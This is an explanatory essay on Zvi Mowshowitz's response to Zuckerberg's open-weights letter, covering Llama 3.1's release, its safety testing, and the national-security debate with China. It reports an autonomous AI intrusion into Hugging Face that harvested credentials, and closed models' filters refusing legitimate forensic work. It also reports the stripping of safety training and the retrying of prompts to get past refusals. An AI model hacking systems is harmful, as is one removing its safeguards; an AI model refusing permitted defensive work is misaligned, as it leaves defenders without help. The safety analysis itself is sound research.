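# Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Mark Zuckerberg's "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward"

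## What did Zuckerberg's letter argue, and what was Mowshowitz's overall verdict?

On 23 July 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, released Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model that outsiders could download, run and alter. The same day Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He predicted that AI would develop as the Linux operating system had, and argued that giving away strong models was good for software developers, for Meta and for the world. A day later the writer Zvi Mowshowitz answered in *Llama Llama-3-405B?* (2024), a post on his Substack newsletter about AI. He had little against the release, but he objected to Zuckerberg's reasoning and to what Meta might do if it applied that reasoning to much more capable models. Mowshowitz called the letter a rehash of old arguments and his own reply a rehash of old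 responses. The letter still mattered, because few companies could afford to train a model of this size and Meta was giving its model away.

### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A language model takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts repeatedly to improve the predictions. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is too much for a home computer's memory but manageable for a company or university that rents a few servers.

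In 2024 most leading developers did not release their models' weights. Customers of closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet sent text to a server and got text back, without access to the weights. Llama had open weights, which anyone could download after accepting Meta's licence.

People who hold the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as a law firm's contracts. They can also distil it by training a smaller, cheaper model on the large model's answers. Mowshowitz expected this kind of model-building to be the main use of the 405B version. One of the first concrete proposals he came across was to fine-tune it into a copy of "Sydney", the erratic personality of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot.

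Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Meta trained the model to refuse some requests during the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, but it also released the earlier version, which hadn't had that training. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-4o too, but only on its own service. In an exchange Mowshowitz quotes, Jeffrey Ladish of the research group Palisade pointed out that OpenAI can shut down an obviously malicious variant of GPT-4o, while Meta can't do the same with Llama. Meta also can't withdraw the model if someone finds a serious fault in it a year later, because the copies people have already downloaded will keep working.

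### Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024

Meta's Llama Team, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describe a model that is large and otherwise conventional. They trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens of text, where Llama 2, a year earlier, had 1.8 trillion. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for a training run at six operations per weight per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. For this model that gives

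6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations,

which matches Meta's own figure and is almost 50 times what the largest Llama 2 took. Meta used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at once. Mowshowitz read the paper and concluded that there was no secret ingredient beyond size, plenty of good data and competent execution. He also noted that the run stayed below 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models that legislators were then debating. The next large Llama, he presumed, would cross it.

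Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, declared the model on par with the best closed ones. Meta's own test results, in percent, support that on some tasks more than on others:

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions across many subjects) | 73.3 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.1 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 89.0 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
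| MATH (competition mathematics) | 73.8 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 88.6 | 85.6 | 88.0 |

On release day, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Introducing Llama 3.1* that the model was competitive with both rivals. Mowshowitz was less impressed. He found Meta's choice of tests odd and its choice of competitors somewhat selective, and most of the few users who reported back to him ranked the model behind GPT-4o and Claude. One user he quotes, Eleanor Berger, compared it to Linux on the desktop, saying that it had many of the features but that few people would pick it for real work.

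Later scores support LeCun on raw ability. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page gives the model 128 points on a composite index of many tests, level with GPT-4o and two points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That ranked it second among the 67 models Epoch was tracking at the time of release. By 2026, the same score ranked it 169th of 248, and the top model had 173 points.

### The letter

Zuckerberg's letter began with the history of Linux. In the early days of high-performance computing, the big technology companies each built their own closed version of the Unix operating system. Linux first gained users because it was cheap and anyone could modify it. It later became more secure than the closed versions and had more tools built for it, and it now runs most cloud servers and most phones. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop the same way. Llama 2 had trailed the leading models, Llama 3 was competitive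 with them, and he expected Llama to become the most advanced from the following year.

Zuckerberg then argues that open weights benefit developers. Organisations have different needs, and open weights let them train, fine-tune and distil models of the right size on their own data. They can keep sensitive data on their own machines and avoid depending on a supplier who might change the model, rewrite the terms or cut them off. He says running the 405B model themselves would cost them roughly half as much as using GPT-4o, and they would be investing in the platform he expects to become the long-term standard.

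Zuckerberg argues that open source AI is good for Meta. He says Apple's fees and rules for iPhone apps have kept Meta from building some of its best ideas, so he wants an AI foundation that no competitor controls. He thinks Llama can become one only if many other firms build tools for it. He also thinks Meta loses little by giving the model away, because rivals will have models nearly as good and Meta's business does not depend on selling access to models. He adds that Meta has benefited before from opening its technology, including its data-centre designs and the programming tools PyTorch and React.

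In the last part, on the world at large, Zuckerberg argues that open models would spread the benefits of AI and keep power from collecting in a few companies. He also holds that they would be safer, because outsiders could examine them for unintended harms and large institutions with more computing power could hold small malicious users in check. On China, he argues that its spies would steal closed models anyway, so closing them would mostly deprive smaller firms, universities and allies of them, and that America's strength lies in open and decentralised innovation.

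### Mowshowitz's verdict

Mowshowitz wrote that he was "fine with this release". He was more than 99% confident that the model was safe enough for practical purposes, and he expected its direct effects to be positive on balance, despite some extra spam and phishing. He based this confidence mostly on what people already knew about other models of roughly GPT-4's ability, and little on Meta's own safety tests. His one substantial reservation was national security. He feared that the weights would help America's rivals build their own models, and he thought this would be the release's largest effect. He called the release a net good if one discounts that concern, and even counting it, he saw no crisis yet.

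Mowshowitz was dismayed by the policy he took the letter to announce. He wrote that Zuckerberg "is pledging fully to plow ahead unless prevented", whatever the situation. He argued that if Meta keeps releasing stronger models, one will eventually be dangerous on a catastrophic scale, tests like Meta's will quite possibly miss the danger, and nobody will be able to take the model back. He would have called the whole affair net good if Zuckerberg had committed to a sensible limit, even one well beyond Llama 3.1.

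That reading goes somewhat further than the letter, in which Zuckerberg never promises to release every future model regardless of what it can do. Mowshowitz inferred the promise because the letter sets no limit and because Zuckerberg's tone had changed. Zuckerberg had earlier talked of opening models when it was safe and when the model itself was not the product, and of perhaps keeping others back. Mowshowitz also drew on a video interview that accompanied the release, which Zuckerberg gave to Rowan Cheung, who runs an AI newsletter. Zuckerberg called the moment an inflection point after which open source would become the standard in AI, with Llama as the standard model, and he forecast billions of AI agents. Mowshowitz found the questions soft and the answers those of a "True Believer".

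Mowshowitz did allow for a kinder explanation, that a chief executive launching an open model has good reason to sound unwavering and might still hold something back when the time came. A year later, Zuckerberg acknowledged that the risks of more advanced AI might call for restraint, as Beatrice Nolan reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* (2025). By August 2026, he was publicly arguing for open source again in a second essay, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

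Zuckerberg compared a world with open models to a world without any. Mowshowitz did not want to ban open models, and called the second world a "fever dream" that hardly anyone was proposing. He thought the real dispute was whether to limit how capable open models may be at a given time, or whether they should have to meet ordinary safety rules. He had "zero problem" with the smaller Llama 3.1 70B, and would not have worried much about the 405B model if he had thought Meta would stop there. He did not say where the limit should be, which is the hardest part of his proposal.

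Mowshowitz also complained that Zuckerberg left out loss of control over AI systems, competitive pressure to run them with less and less supervision, and the impossibility of undoing a mistake. He remarked that one could read most of the letter without noticing that it was about AI and not Linux. He overstated the point when he wrote that Zuckerberg never mentions catastrophic risk. Zuckerberg includes "truly catastrophic science fiction scenarios for humanity" among unintended harms, and answers them with his general argument about outside scrutiny.

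### Is Llama open source?

Many programmers objected to the letter's title. In software, open source means that anyone may use, study, change and share a program for any purpose. Most of the industry follows the definition maintained by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation.

Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 has conditions that do not fit the established definition of open source. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release must ask Meta for separate permission. Everyone else must obey Meta's acceptable use policy, and anyone who uses Llama to improve another model and then distributes that model must give it a name beginning with "Llama". In *Case-in-Point*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one participant saw little point in reopening the matter, because the organisation had already declared that the Llama 2 licence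 was not open source and the new one differed only in minor ways. The same participant partly defended Zuckerberg, arguing that the established definition deals with licences for source code and that in some countries copyright does not cover the results of AI training, so it is unclear how an open source licence would apply to weights. The organisation was drafting a separate definition for AI to deal with this.

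Meta also withheld the training data and the full training code. The Linux news site LWN, in *Zuckerberg: Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), called Llama's claim to be open source "debatable at best", but granted that it was more open than many alternatives. Its readers argued over what counts as the source of a language model. One observed that about a thousand lines of C can run a model, so publishing that code reveals very little. Another likened the weights to a compiled program, the training data to its source code and the training procedure to the build instructions.

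The second reader's comparison seems the right one for judging Zuckerberg's analogy. Linux users could take the source, rebuild the system and continue without its original authors, whereas Llama users can only adjust what Meta gives them. Fine-tuning could not have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3.1, and for the next generation users have to wait for Meta or find thousands of chips and a data set of their own. Mowshowitz made a related point when he called Meta an open weights company that sensibly guards plenty of its internal methods. He was not asking for more openness, though, since releasing all the data and code under a free licence would satisfy the programmers but strengthen his own objection if the model were sufficiently dangerous.

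### Other reactions

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recommended the letter as a good summary of all the major arguments for an open AI ecosystem. Mowshowitz found this useful because, if advocates agreed that these were the major arguments, he could write one polished answer and consider the matter closed until someone raised new ones. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported that doubters questioned Meta's motives, saying it had come late to AI and hoped to disrupt the field by giving away a powerful model.

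Some people who welcomed the release did not accept the letter's reasoning. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, thought releasing the 405B model was beneficial but rejected the claim that theft makes secrecy pointless. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who stresses the value of openness, had been looking forward to the model and praised Meta for releasing it. He also warned that the day was approaching when releasing a frontier model this way would be irresponsible and dangerous, and Mowshowitz pointed to that warning as what Zuckerberg's letter was missing.

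## Does releasing model weights make AI safer?

Zuckerberg's letter did not allow for the day that Critch warned of. He argued that open models would be safer than closed ones, and began by dividing harms into two kinds. Unintentional harm happens although nobody running the system wants it, as when a chatbot gives bad medical advice or, in more futuristic cases, a model copies itself or pursues some goal so single-mindedly that humanity suffers. Intentional harm comes from people who use a model to do damage.

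Zuckerberg also proposed judging a model by whether it helps someone do more harm than search results already would. TIME highlighted the letter's suggestion that closed companies may warn about open models because they make money by selling access.

### Public scrutiny

The scrutiny argument comes from software security. Anyone can read Linux's code, so many people look for flaws in it, and when someone publishes a fix, every user has a reason to install it. Zuckerberg expected the same of open models.

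Outsiders learn things from weights that they couldn't learn through a chat window. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists safety research that needs access to weights, including some of its own, as one of the benefits of openness. Mowshowitz also thought transparency was an advantage overall, but he objected that Zuckerberg treated it as the only consideration.

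Mowshowitz's main point was about incentives. A flaw in someone's copy of Linux mostly hurts that person, who therefore wants it fixed and can usually fix it and try again. He expected neither to be true of much more capable AI. If researchers discover that a model is good at writing malware, the people who downloaded it for that purpose won't want it fixed.

The harm doesn't require malice either. A firm might stop requiring employees to approve each step its AI agents take because the agents close more deals that way. Its competitors might then do the same to keep up, and other people would suffer much of the harm if the agents went wrong. Mowshowitz complained that Zuckerberg's two categories cover only bad actors and mistakes, whereas harm can also result from everyone following their own incentives. He conceded that "intentional" could be stretched to cover knowingly taking risks, but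 then it would apply to every company and government to some degree, including Meta.

Zuckerberg described such a case in his second essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (2026). He wrote that once AI systems can improve themselves, any lab that doesn't devote substantial computing power to this will fall behind. He wanted labs to watch such systems closely and coordinate if they saw harmful behaviour. Inspecting the weights might reveal that behaviour, but it would not remove the competitive pressure to continue.

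The essay also has a new version of the scrutiny argument. Zuckerberg reasons that people won't adopt personal AI agents they can't trust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, developers must have solved the problem of aligning them with individuals' interests. But users can judge well only whether an agent serves them, and they have much less reason to notice or care what it does to strangers. Zuckerberg relies on other people's agents to counter any harm to those strangers.

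### Defenders with more computing power

In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check bad actors. He pointed to Meta's large-scale use of AI to catch people who abuse its social networks.

Mowshowitz thought the example of Meta's networks weakened Zuckerberg's argument. Meta can protect its networks, to the extent that it does, because its tools are better than the attackers'. If it gives attackers the same model, it loses that part of its advantage and has to rely on computing power alone. Mowshowitz found no argument in the letter that computing power would decide such contests, or that identical tools would favour defence over attack. He added that many kinds of misuse have no obvious defender in Meta's position.

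More computing power certainly helps a defender, who can check more code and watch more traffic. How much it helps depends on what the attacker needs. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 10,000 computer systems share a flaw and that defenders manage to patch 99.9% of them:

10,000 × (1 − 0.999) = 10 systems still open.

If a thief wants to rob as many systems as possible, the defenders have cut the possible damage by a factor of a thousand. But ten openings may be enough for an attacker who needs only one way into an important network, and a capable model makes them easier to find. Biological weapons pose a similar problem, because one successful attack can kill a great many people even if most attempts are stopped.

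By August 2026 Zuckerberg had extended the argument. In Meta's essay he says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases unfairly, but if everyone had one, the courts would work better than they do today. He argues likewise that one person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had such a system, people would use it to harden every network. But a lawsuit has two sides, a judge and a chance to appeal, while someone who releases a pathogen faces no opponent at the moment of release.

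Zuckerberg also moved closer to Mowshowitz's position in two ways. He now expected defenders to have more advanced models in some cases, as well as more computing power. He also proposed that leading labs give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that engineers could find and repair weaknesses in critical systems early. In both cases, defenders would have better tools than attackers, at least for a while. But Zuckerberg wanted to avoid meaningful delays to public release, and the head start would help less if the models were released before the repairs were finished.

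He was more tentative about biology. He noted that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, and he wanted governments to focus on controlling physical materials and approving treatments faster. He wrote that the strategy should change if harmful examples began to emerge. That is reasonable for a service that its owner can change overnight, but an open-weight model would stay in circulation after producing the first harmful example.

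All of this assumes that people remain in charge of their AI systems. Mowshowitz wrote in 2024 that the argument fails entirely if a small actor's AI becomes more than a tool. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which wants governments to pause advanced AI development, raised the same problem after the second essay. The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted him asking what made Meta think that anyone could control something exponentially smarter and faster.

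### The Hugging Face intrusion

Zuckerberg can point to a real case. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters of machines before the company's AI-assisted monitoring helped to expose it.

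The staff wanted to use AI to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials had to leave the company.

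Zuckerberg cited this as a case of a company using open models to patch vulnerabilities. Hugging Face did close the holes, but it credits GLM-5.2 only with the forensic analysis. It also wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own infrastructure before an attack.

Fortune (2026) later identified the models that refused much of the work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. It also reported that OpenAI had acknowledged that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released, drove the intrusion. Fortune described the AI as merely completing a task, which would make this an unintended harm in Zuckerberg's terms.

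Keeping weights private did not prevent the attack, and the victims got help from an open model when closed ones refused. Both facts challenge the assumption that closed models are safe. Closed providers could, however, fix much of the problem by verifying defenders in advance and relaxing the filters for them, although a victim would then have to send sensitive data to an outside company. The incident shows that defenders benefit from open models, but it doesn't answer Mowshowitz's main question, whether attackers would benefit more, because the attacking system ran on closed models.

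### Meta's tests of Llama 3.1

For a model already being considered for release, the practical question is its marginal risk, meaning how much harm it adds to what people could do without it. Meta's uplift tests match the baseline in Zuckerberg's letter because they compare people who have only the internet with people who also have Llama.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta tested whether its models help people plan chemical and biological attacks. Meta gave teams of two people six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. Some teams had no formal training and others had a moderate amount. The control teams used the internet, while the others also had Llama 3 models with web search, tools for running code and a preloaded collection of hundreds of scientific papers. Specialists scored the plans at four stages, from obtaining an agent to delivering it, for qualities such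 as scientific accuracy and the chance of success. Meta found that the teams with Llama 3 did not score significantly higher, either overall or when it analyzed the two larger models or the chemical and biological scenarios separately. Meta said it had checked that the sample was large enough, but it published neither the number of teams nor their scores.

For the hacking study in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security. Each spent an hour on a simulated break-in without a language model, then an hour on another break-in of similar difficulty with Llama 3.1 405B. With the model, the novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less per phase. The experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither difference was statistically significant, because individual results varied widely.

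Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a study like this can detect only large effects. The order of the sessions was also a problem, because participants may have done better in the second hour after practising in the first, or worse because some were running late for meetings. The results make a dramatic improvement unlikely but are compatible with a modest one for novices, the people a release would be most likely to turn into new attackers.

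Mowshowitz's more basic objection was that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, so testers need a version without them, ideally one also fine-tuned and equipped for the dangerous task. He would accept a finding of "insignificant uplift" only if the testers had a deliberately unsafe version, and even then only partly. He had the same doubt about Meta's red team, the specialists who try to make a model misbehave, because they concentrated on attacks through prompts, while a real attacker could retrain the model.

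Meta did some of what Mowshowitz asked. Wan and colleagues tested whether a version of Llama without safety tuning could talk simulated victims into compromising their own security. Human graders rated its persuasiveness 2.62 out of 5, slightly below GPT-4 Turbo's 2.90. The tools in the weapons study also made Llama stronger than a plain chatbot. But Meta did not state which version participants used in either uplift test, and the team that tested Llama as an autonomous hacker did not fine-tune it for that test. In those runs it found open services on the target network but failed to exploit any of them.

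In the Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1*, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology notes that the release also appeared to lack tests or mitigations for racial and gender bias.

The day after Meta released the 405B model, Jeffrey Ladish publicly asked whether the release was good for the world, and said that Palisade had stripped the safety training from the smaller Llama 3 70B quickly and very cheaply. Joshua Saxe, who worked on Meta's security tests, replied that he respected the concern and pointed to the published evaluations and to three protective tools that Meta was releasing or improving. In Meta's own tests, one of its filters, Llama Guard 3, cut the model's policy violations by an average of 65% but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. The filter is useful to a company running a public service, but it doesn't address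 Ladish's concern because a malicious user can leave it off.

When someone asked whether open models had done any serious damage yet, Ladish said most AI-assisted attacks he had seen used GPT-4, because attackers also want the best model. He thought Llama 3.1 405B might be the first open model some attackers would prefer.

### Testing what an attacker could build

A year later OpenAI ran the kind of test that Mowshowitz had wanted. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier developers for measuring how often the released version of a model refuses unsafe requests, since a determined attacker won't be using that version. They cite the Llama 3 paper as an example.

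They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its general ability. Then they trained it to solve biology problems using a web browser, and separately trained it on hacking challenges.

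Testing only the released version of a model can be misleading. For example, the released model scored zero on a set of long written questions about biological risk because it refused to answer, but it scored above human experts after the additional training. It still scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even with training aimed at that weakness.

OpenAI compared the altered model with o3, a closed model that it had judged below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. In tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the two scored about the same on average, and gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1. In hacking, gpt-oss still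 did worse than o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either field.

This is much better evidence than Meta's, although it comes from a company that wanted to release the model and relies more on test questions than on people attempting a task. Zuckerberg compared a model with a search engine, while Wallace and colleagues also compared theirs with other open models and found that, on most biology tests, at least one of those already scored about as well. That is the right comparison for a single release decision, but it can mislead over a series of releases, because each developer can truthfully report a small gain over the last open model while the total gain over a search engine keeps growing. A fixed limit such as "High" guards against this if developers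 keep to it.

### The shrinking delay

How soon open models might reach such a limit depends on how far they trail closed ones. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the general gap at four to eight months, using outside data. In 2026, AISI ran its own hacking tests on 70 short tasks and several simulated corporate networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released that June, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On the networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, it matched one from almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

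Safeguards barely interfered with the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model, occasionally refused a task, but a few retries got past the refusals. Price was not much of a barrier either. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek.

AISI lists several limits. The simulated networks had no active defenders, the testers did not tune the open models for the work, and the results do not cover biology. They also do not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large advances that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

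AISI treats the delay as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before comparable abilities are available without safeguards. The length of the delay in months roughly measures the advantage from better tools that Mowshowitz describes. If Llama had become the most advanced model and Meta had released its weights immediately, as Zuckerberg's 2024 predictions implied, defenders would have had no such time unless Meta had given them the model early.

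Mowshowitz's estimates of the risk rose as open models improved. In July 2026, before the planned release of Kimi K3's weights, he put the chance that people would regret the release at about 10%, and the chance that it would prove a rather serious mistake at about 2%. He expected Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to be the most capable open model yet. He thought the most likely result was a modest rise in ordinary trouble, and he almost entirely ruled out widespread chaos. But he saw no explicit safeguards against misuse, and it bothered him that nobody was routinely testing open models for biological risk.

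These numbers are one writer's judgement, and he did not derive them from a model of attacks. They do show why he could tolerate a single release and still fear the policy. If ten releases each carried an independent 2% chance of being a serious mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake would be

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%,

and Mowshowitz expected the risk per release to grow as the models improved.

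## Does releasing weights help the United States against China?

Mowshowitz expected Llama 3.1 to matter most for national security, and he and Zuckerberg disagreed most on that subject. Zuckerberg wrote that releasing models openly would help the United States stay ahead of China. Mowshowitz called such arguments "essentially gaslighting".

Zuckerberg's reasoning in the letter has four steps:

1. China is very good at espionage, most technology companies are badly protected, and a model fits on a thumb drive, so stealing one is "relatively easy".
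2. If American models were all closed, a few big companies and China would therefore have them, while start-ups, universities and allies would miss out.
3. America's advantage is open and decentralised innovation, so forcing developers to work in secret makes it more likely that America won't lead at all.
4. The best strategy is therefore to build a strong open ecosystem, with the leading companies working closely with the government and its allies so that they benefit first.

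In a Bloomberg interview that month, Zuckerberg said it was unreasonable to aim for a lead of five or ten years but reasonable to aim for a "perpetual" lead of six to eight months, the Express Tribune reported. According to Coconote's *Zuckaissance*, a transcript of the interview, he also wanted national defence to have a lasting first-mover advantage, and he admitted that he did not know much about China's progress in AI. He did not explain how a release that everyone can download on the same day would give anyone that advantage.

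### Can companies keep a model secret?

Mowshowitz agreed that security at the leading labs was "woefully inadequate" and concluded that they should improve it. Meta already tried to protect its own training methods, so it evidently thought some secrets were worth keeping. He also argued that anyone who believes the theft argument should be more cautious about building powerful AI, whatever they think about releasing it. If America's enemies will get hold of anything American companies build, they will also get the first really dangerous model, so the time to stop such a model is before anyone trains it.

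But Mowshowitz was attacking a stronger claim than the one in the letter. He wrote that Zuckerberg had declared it impossible to protect models from China, both in the letter and in an interview with Rowan Cheung. In the letter, Zuckerberg says only that theft is relatively easy, given how most companies operate. The written excerpts in Cheung's *Exclusive interview with Mark Zuckerberg* don't contain the stronger claim either. However, they omit the discussion of global competition, which takes up a little over two minutes of the video, Cheung's *Mark Zuckerberg on Llama 3.1, Open Source, AI Agents, Safety, and more* (2024), so Zuckerberg may have gone further on camera. The difference matters because companies can fix poor security, but they would have no reason to try if protection were impossible.

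Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of the Tezos blockchain, disputed the stronger claim, saying that China had failed to steal or copy several key military technologies, such as the design of nuclear submarine propellers. But he had no doubt that China could build something like Llama 3.1 by itself, because the model had never involved much secret knowledge.

Other military secrets have been less well protected. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how China stole many of the plans for an advanced fighter jet and built a lookalike. The spies broke into some of the less secure companies on the project and used that access to reach others. An AI developer that rents its servers and shares its model with cloud companies has a similar weakness.

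Lennart Heim, the AI policy researcher, argued that weights are easier to guard than code or ideas because they are so large. Suppose, as an illustration, that the owner of Llama 3.1 405B let only one megabyte per second leave the servers, which is enough to send text to several thousand users at once. Copying all 810 gigabytes through that connection would take

810,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 810,000 seconds ≈ 9.4 days,

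which gives the owner time to notice. A thief who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would still need more than two days. An employee with a hard drive could get around the limit, so the company would also have to control who can touch the machines. An idea for training better models, by contrast, can leave the building in somebody's head.

Heim didn't think this would be easy, and he pointed to a report by his colleagues on how to do it, apparently the one by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND. A year later, the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said the labs were still not protected against a state that made them a priority target. The speaker's example was an engineer who had taken more than 500 documents about chip design from Google. That example supports Zuckerberg's low opinion of corporate security, although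 the engineer took documents rather than a model, which is roughly what Heim would predict.

### What secrecy is worth if it may fail

Heim also objected that theft and release differ even if China gets the weights either way. A thief keeps the stolen weights secret so that it can exploit them and retain access to the victim's systems, while a release gives the model to everyone, including criminals and other states that could never have stolen it.

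Timing matters too. As another illustration, suppose that a model is useful for 12 months and that there is a 50% chance that a rival steals it after six. If its developer keeps the weights secret, the rival can expect

0.5 × (12 − 6) = 3 months of use,

compared with 12 months if the developer releases them on the first day. Zuckerberg's conclusion that secrecy achieves almost nothing needs theft to be nearly certain and nearly immediate. Even if the rival were sure to steal the model after two months, secrecy would still save those two months.

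The sum includes only what China gains. It omits the model's value to allies and American developers, and the influence that comes from setting the standard. If engineers around the world build their tools for an American model, its developer has more say over how the technology grows, and people trained on those tools are more likely to choose the next American model. These benefits could outweigh nine extra months of Chinese use, particularly for a model that China could soon match.

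Keeping a model's weights private doesn't stop allies from using it, however. In 2024 a German start-up could pay to use GPT-4o, but it couldn't get the weights. Zuckerberg made this distinction when he told Cheung that many people had no way to fine-tune or build their own state-of-the-art models. Whether releasing weights helps the United States therefore depends on how much more useful a model becomes when people can change it and run it themselves, and whether Americans and their allies gain more from that than China does.

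Mowshowitz thought the answer was obviously no. Nobody maintains Linux to give America the lead in operating systems, he wrote, and it won't. Most technology companies run on open source software, but he thought this was a poor reason to give the same help to Chinese companies and China's government. The comparison is fair within limits, but Zuckerberg could reply that two countries can use the same software very differently. America has many start-ups, ample investment money and large cloud companies. If these let it do more with a free model than China can, the release could widen its lead. Zuckerberg asserted that openness favours America but gave no evidence of how large the effect is.

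### What happened to the American lead

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at People's Liberation Army institutes, had fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion weights into ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. This was the first prominent case of Chinese military interest in Llama. The researchers had described ChatBIT in a paper that June, a month before Zuckerberg's letter. Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. It added that a single outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so heavily in AI.

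Meta's second point is stronger than its first. A licence can't stop an army from using a file it already has. ChatBIT does confirm that military users will use whatever models they can get, but it was a small experiment with a weak model, and nothing in the report suggests that it changed China's military position.

DeepSeek R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, was a more serious test. It was one of the first open models trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek built it on its own base model and used Llama only for two of the six smaller models it released with R1. Mowshowitz had feared that Llama would speed up rivals' work. It probably helped a little, but China's strongest developers didn't depend on it.

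By mid-2026 Chinese companies led in open models. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert, who has built open models, ranked AI companies by their best model. Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second with closed models. The Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai came third and fifth, each with an open model or the promise of one. Meta was sixth. The American company Thinking Machines had just released an open model called Inkling, which Lambert thought was strong but not in the same class as Moonshot's.

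This fits poorly with Zuckerberg's third step. America still led, but with closed models, which he had thought would endanger its position, while China led in the open ecosystem that was supposed to be America's strength. This doesn't show that closing models caused the American lead, since Anthropic and OpenAI also had far more money and computing power than their Chinese rivals.

The Chinese companies' reasons for releasing weights give Zuckerberg's argument more support. According to Lambert, most of them wanted to build the best models they could, much like Anthropic or OpenAI, and released the weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area. In the same week that Moonshot announced its new model, Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open source AI and to spreading it around the world. So releasing weights does seem to bring influence,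 as Zuckerberg had said it would, but it does so for any country whose companies do it.

### How far behind is Kimi K3?

Moonshot offered its new model, Kimi K3, as a service in mid-July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, almost seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B, but it doesn't use them all at once. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so much of it consists of separate parts, called experts, and each token passes through only 16 of the 896. Moonshot says that this and other changes let K3 get about 2.5 times as much out of its computing power as its predecessor, Kimi K2, did.

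Estimates of the lag differ. Lambert thought K3 had cut the gap from a disputed six to nine months to about three to five. Mowshowitz put it at four months or more, and his best guess was six. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, judged that the model's initial training was about eight months behind but that it had some advantages elsewhere. They disagree partly about what to measure. K3 scored near the top on several public tests, but Mowshowitz expected it to do somewhat worse in practice. He also thought its later training was closer to that of the best closed models than its initial training on text was.

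All these estimates are near or below the six-to-eight-month lead that Zuckerberg called reasonable in 2024. Mowshowitz added that AI now progressed more in a month than before, so a lead of the same length can mean a larger difference in ability.

### The quarrel over distillation

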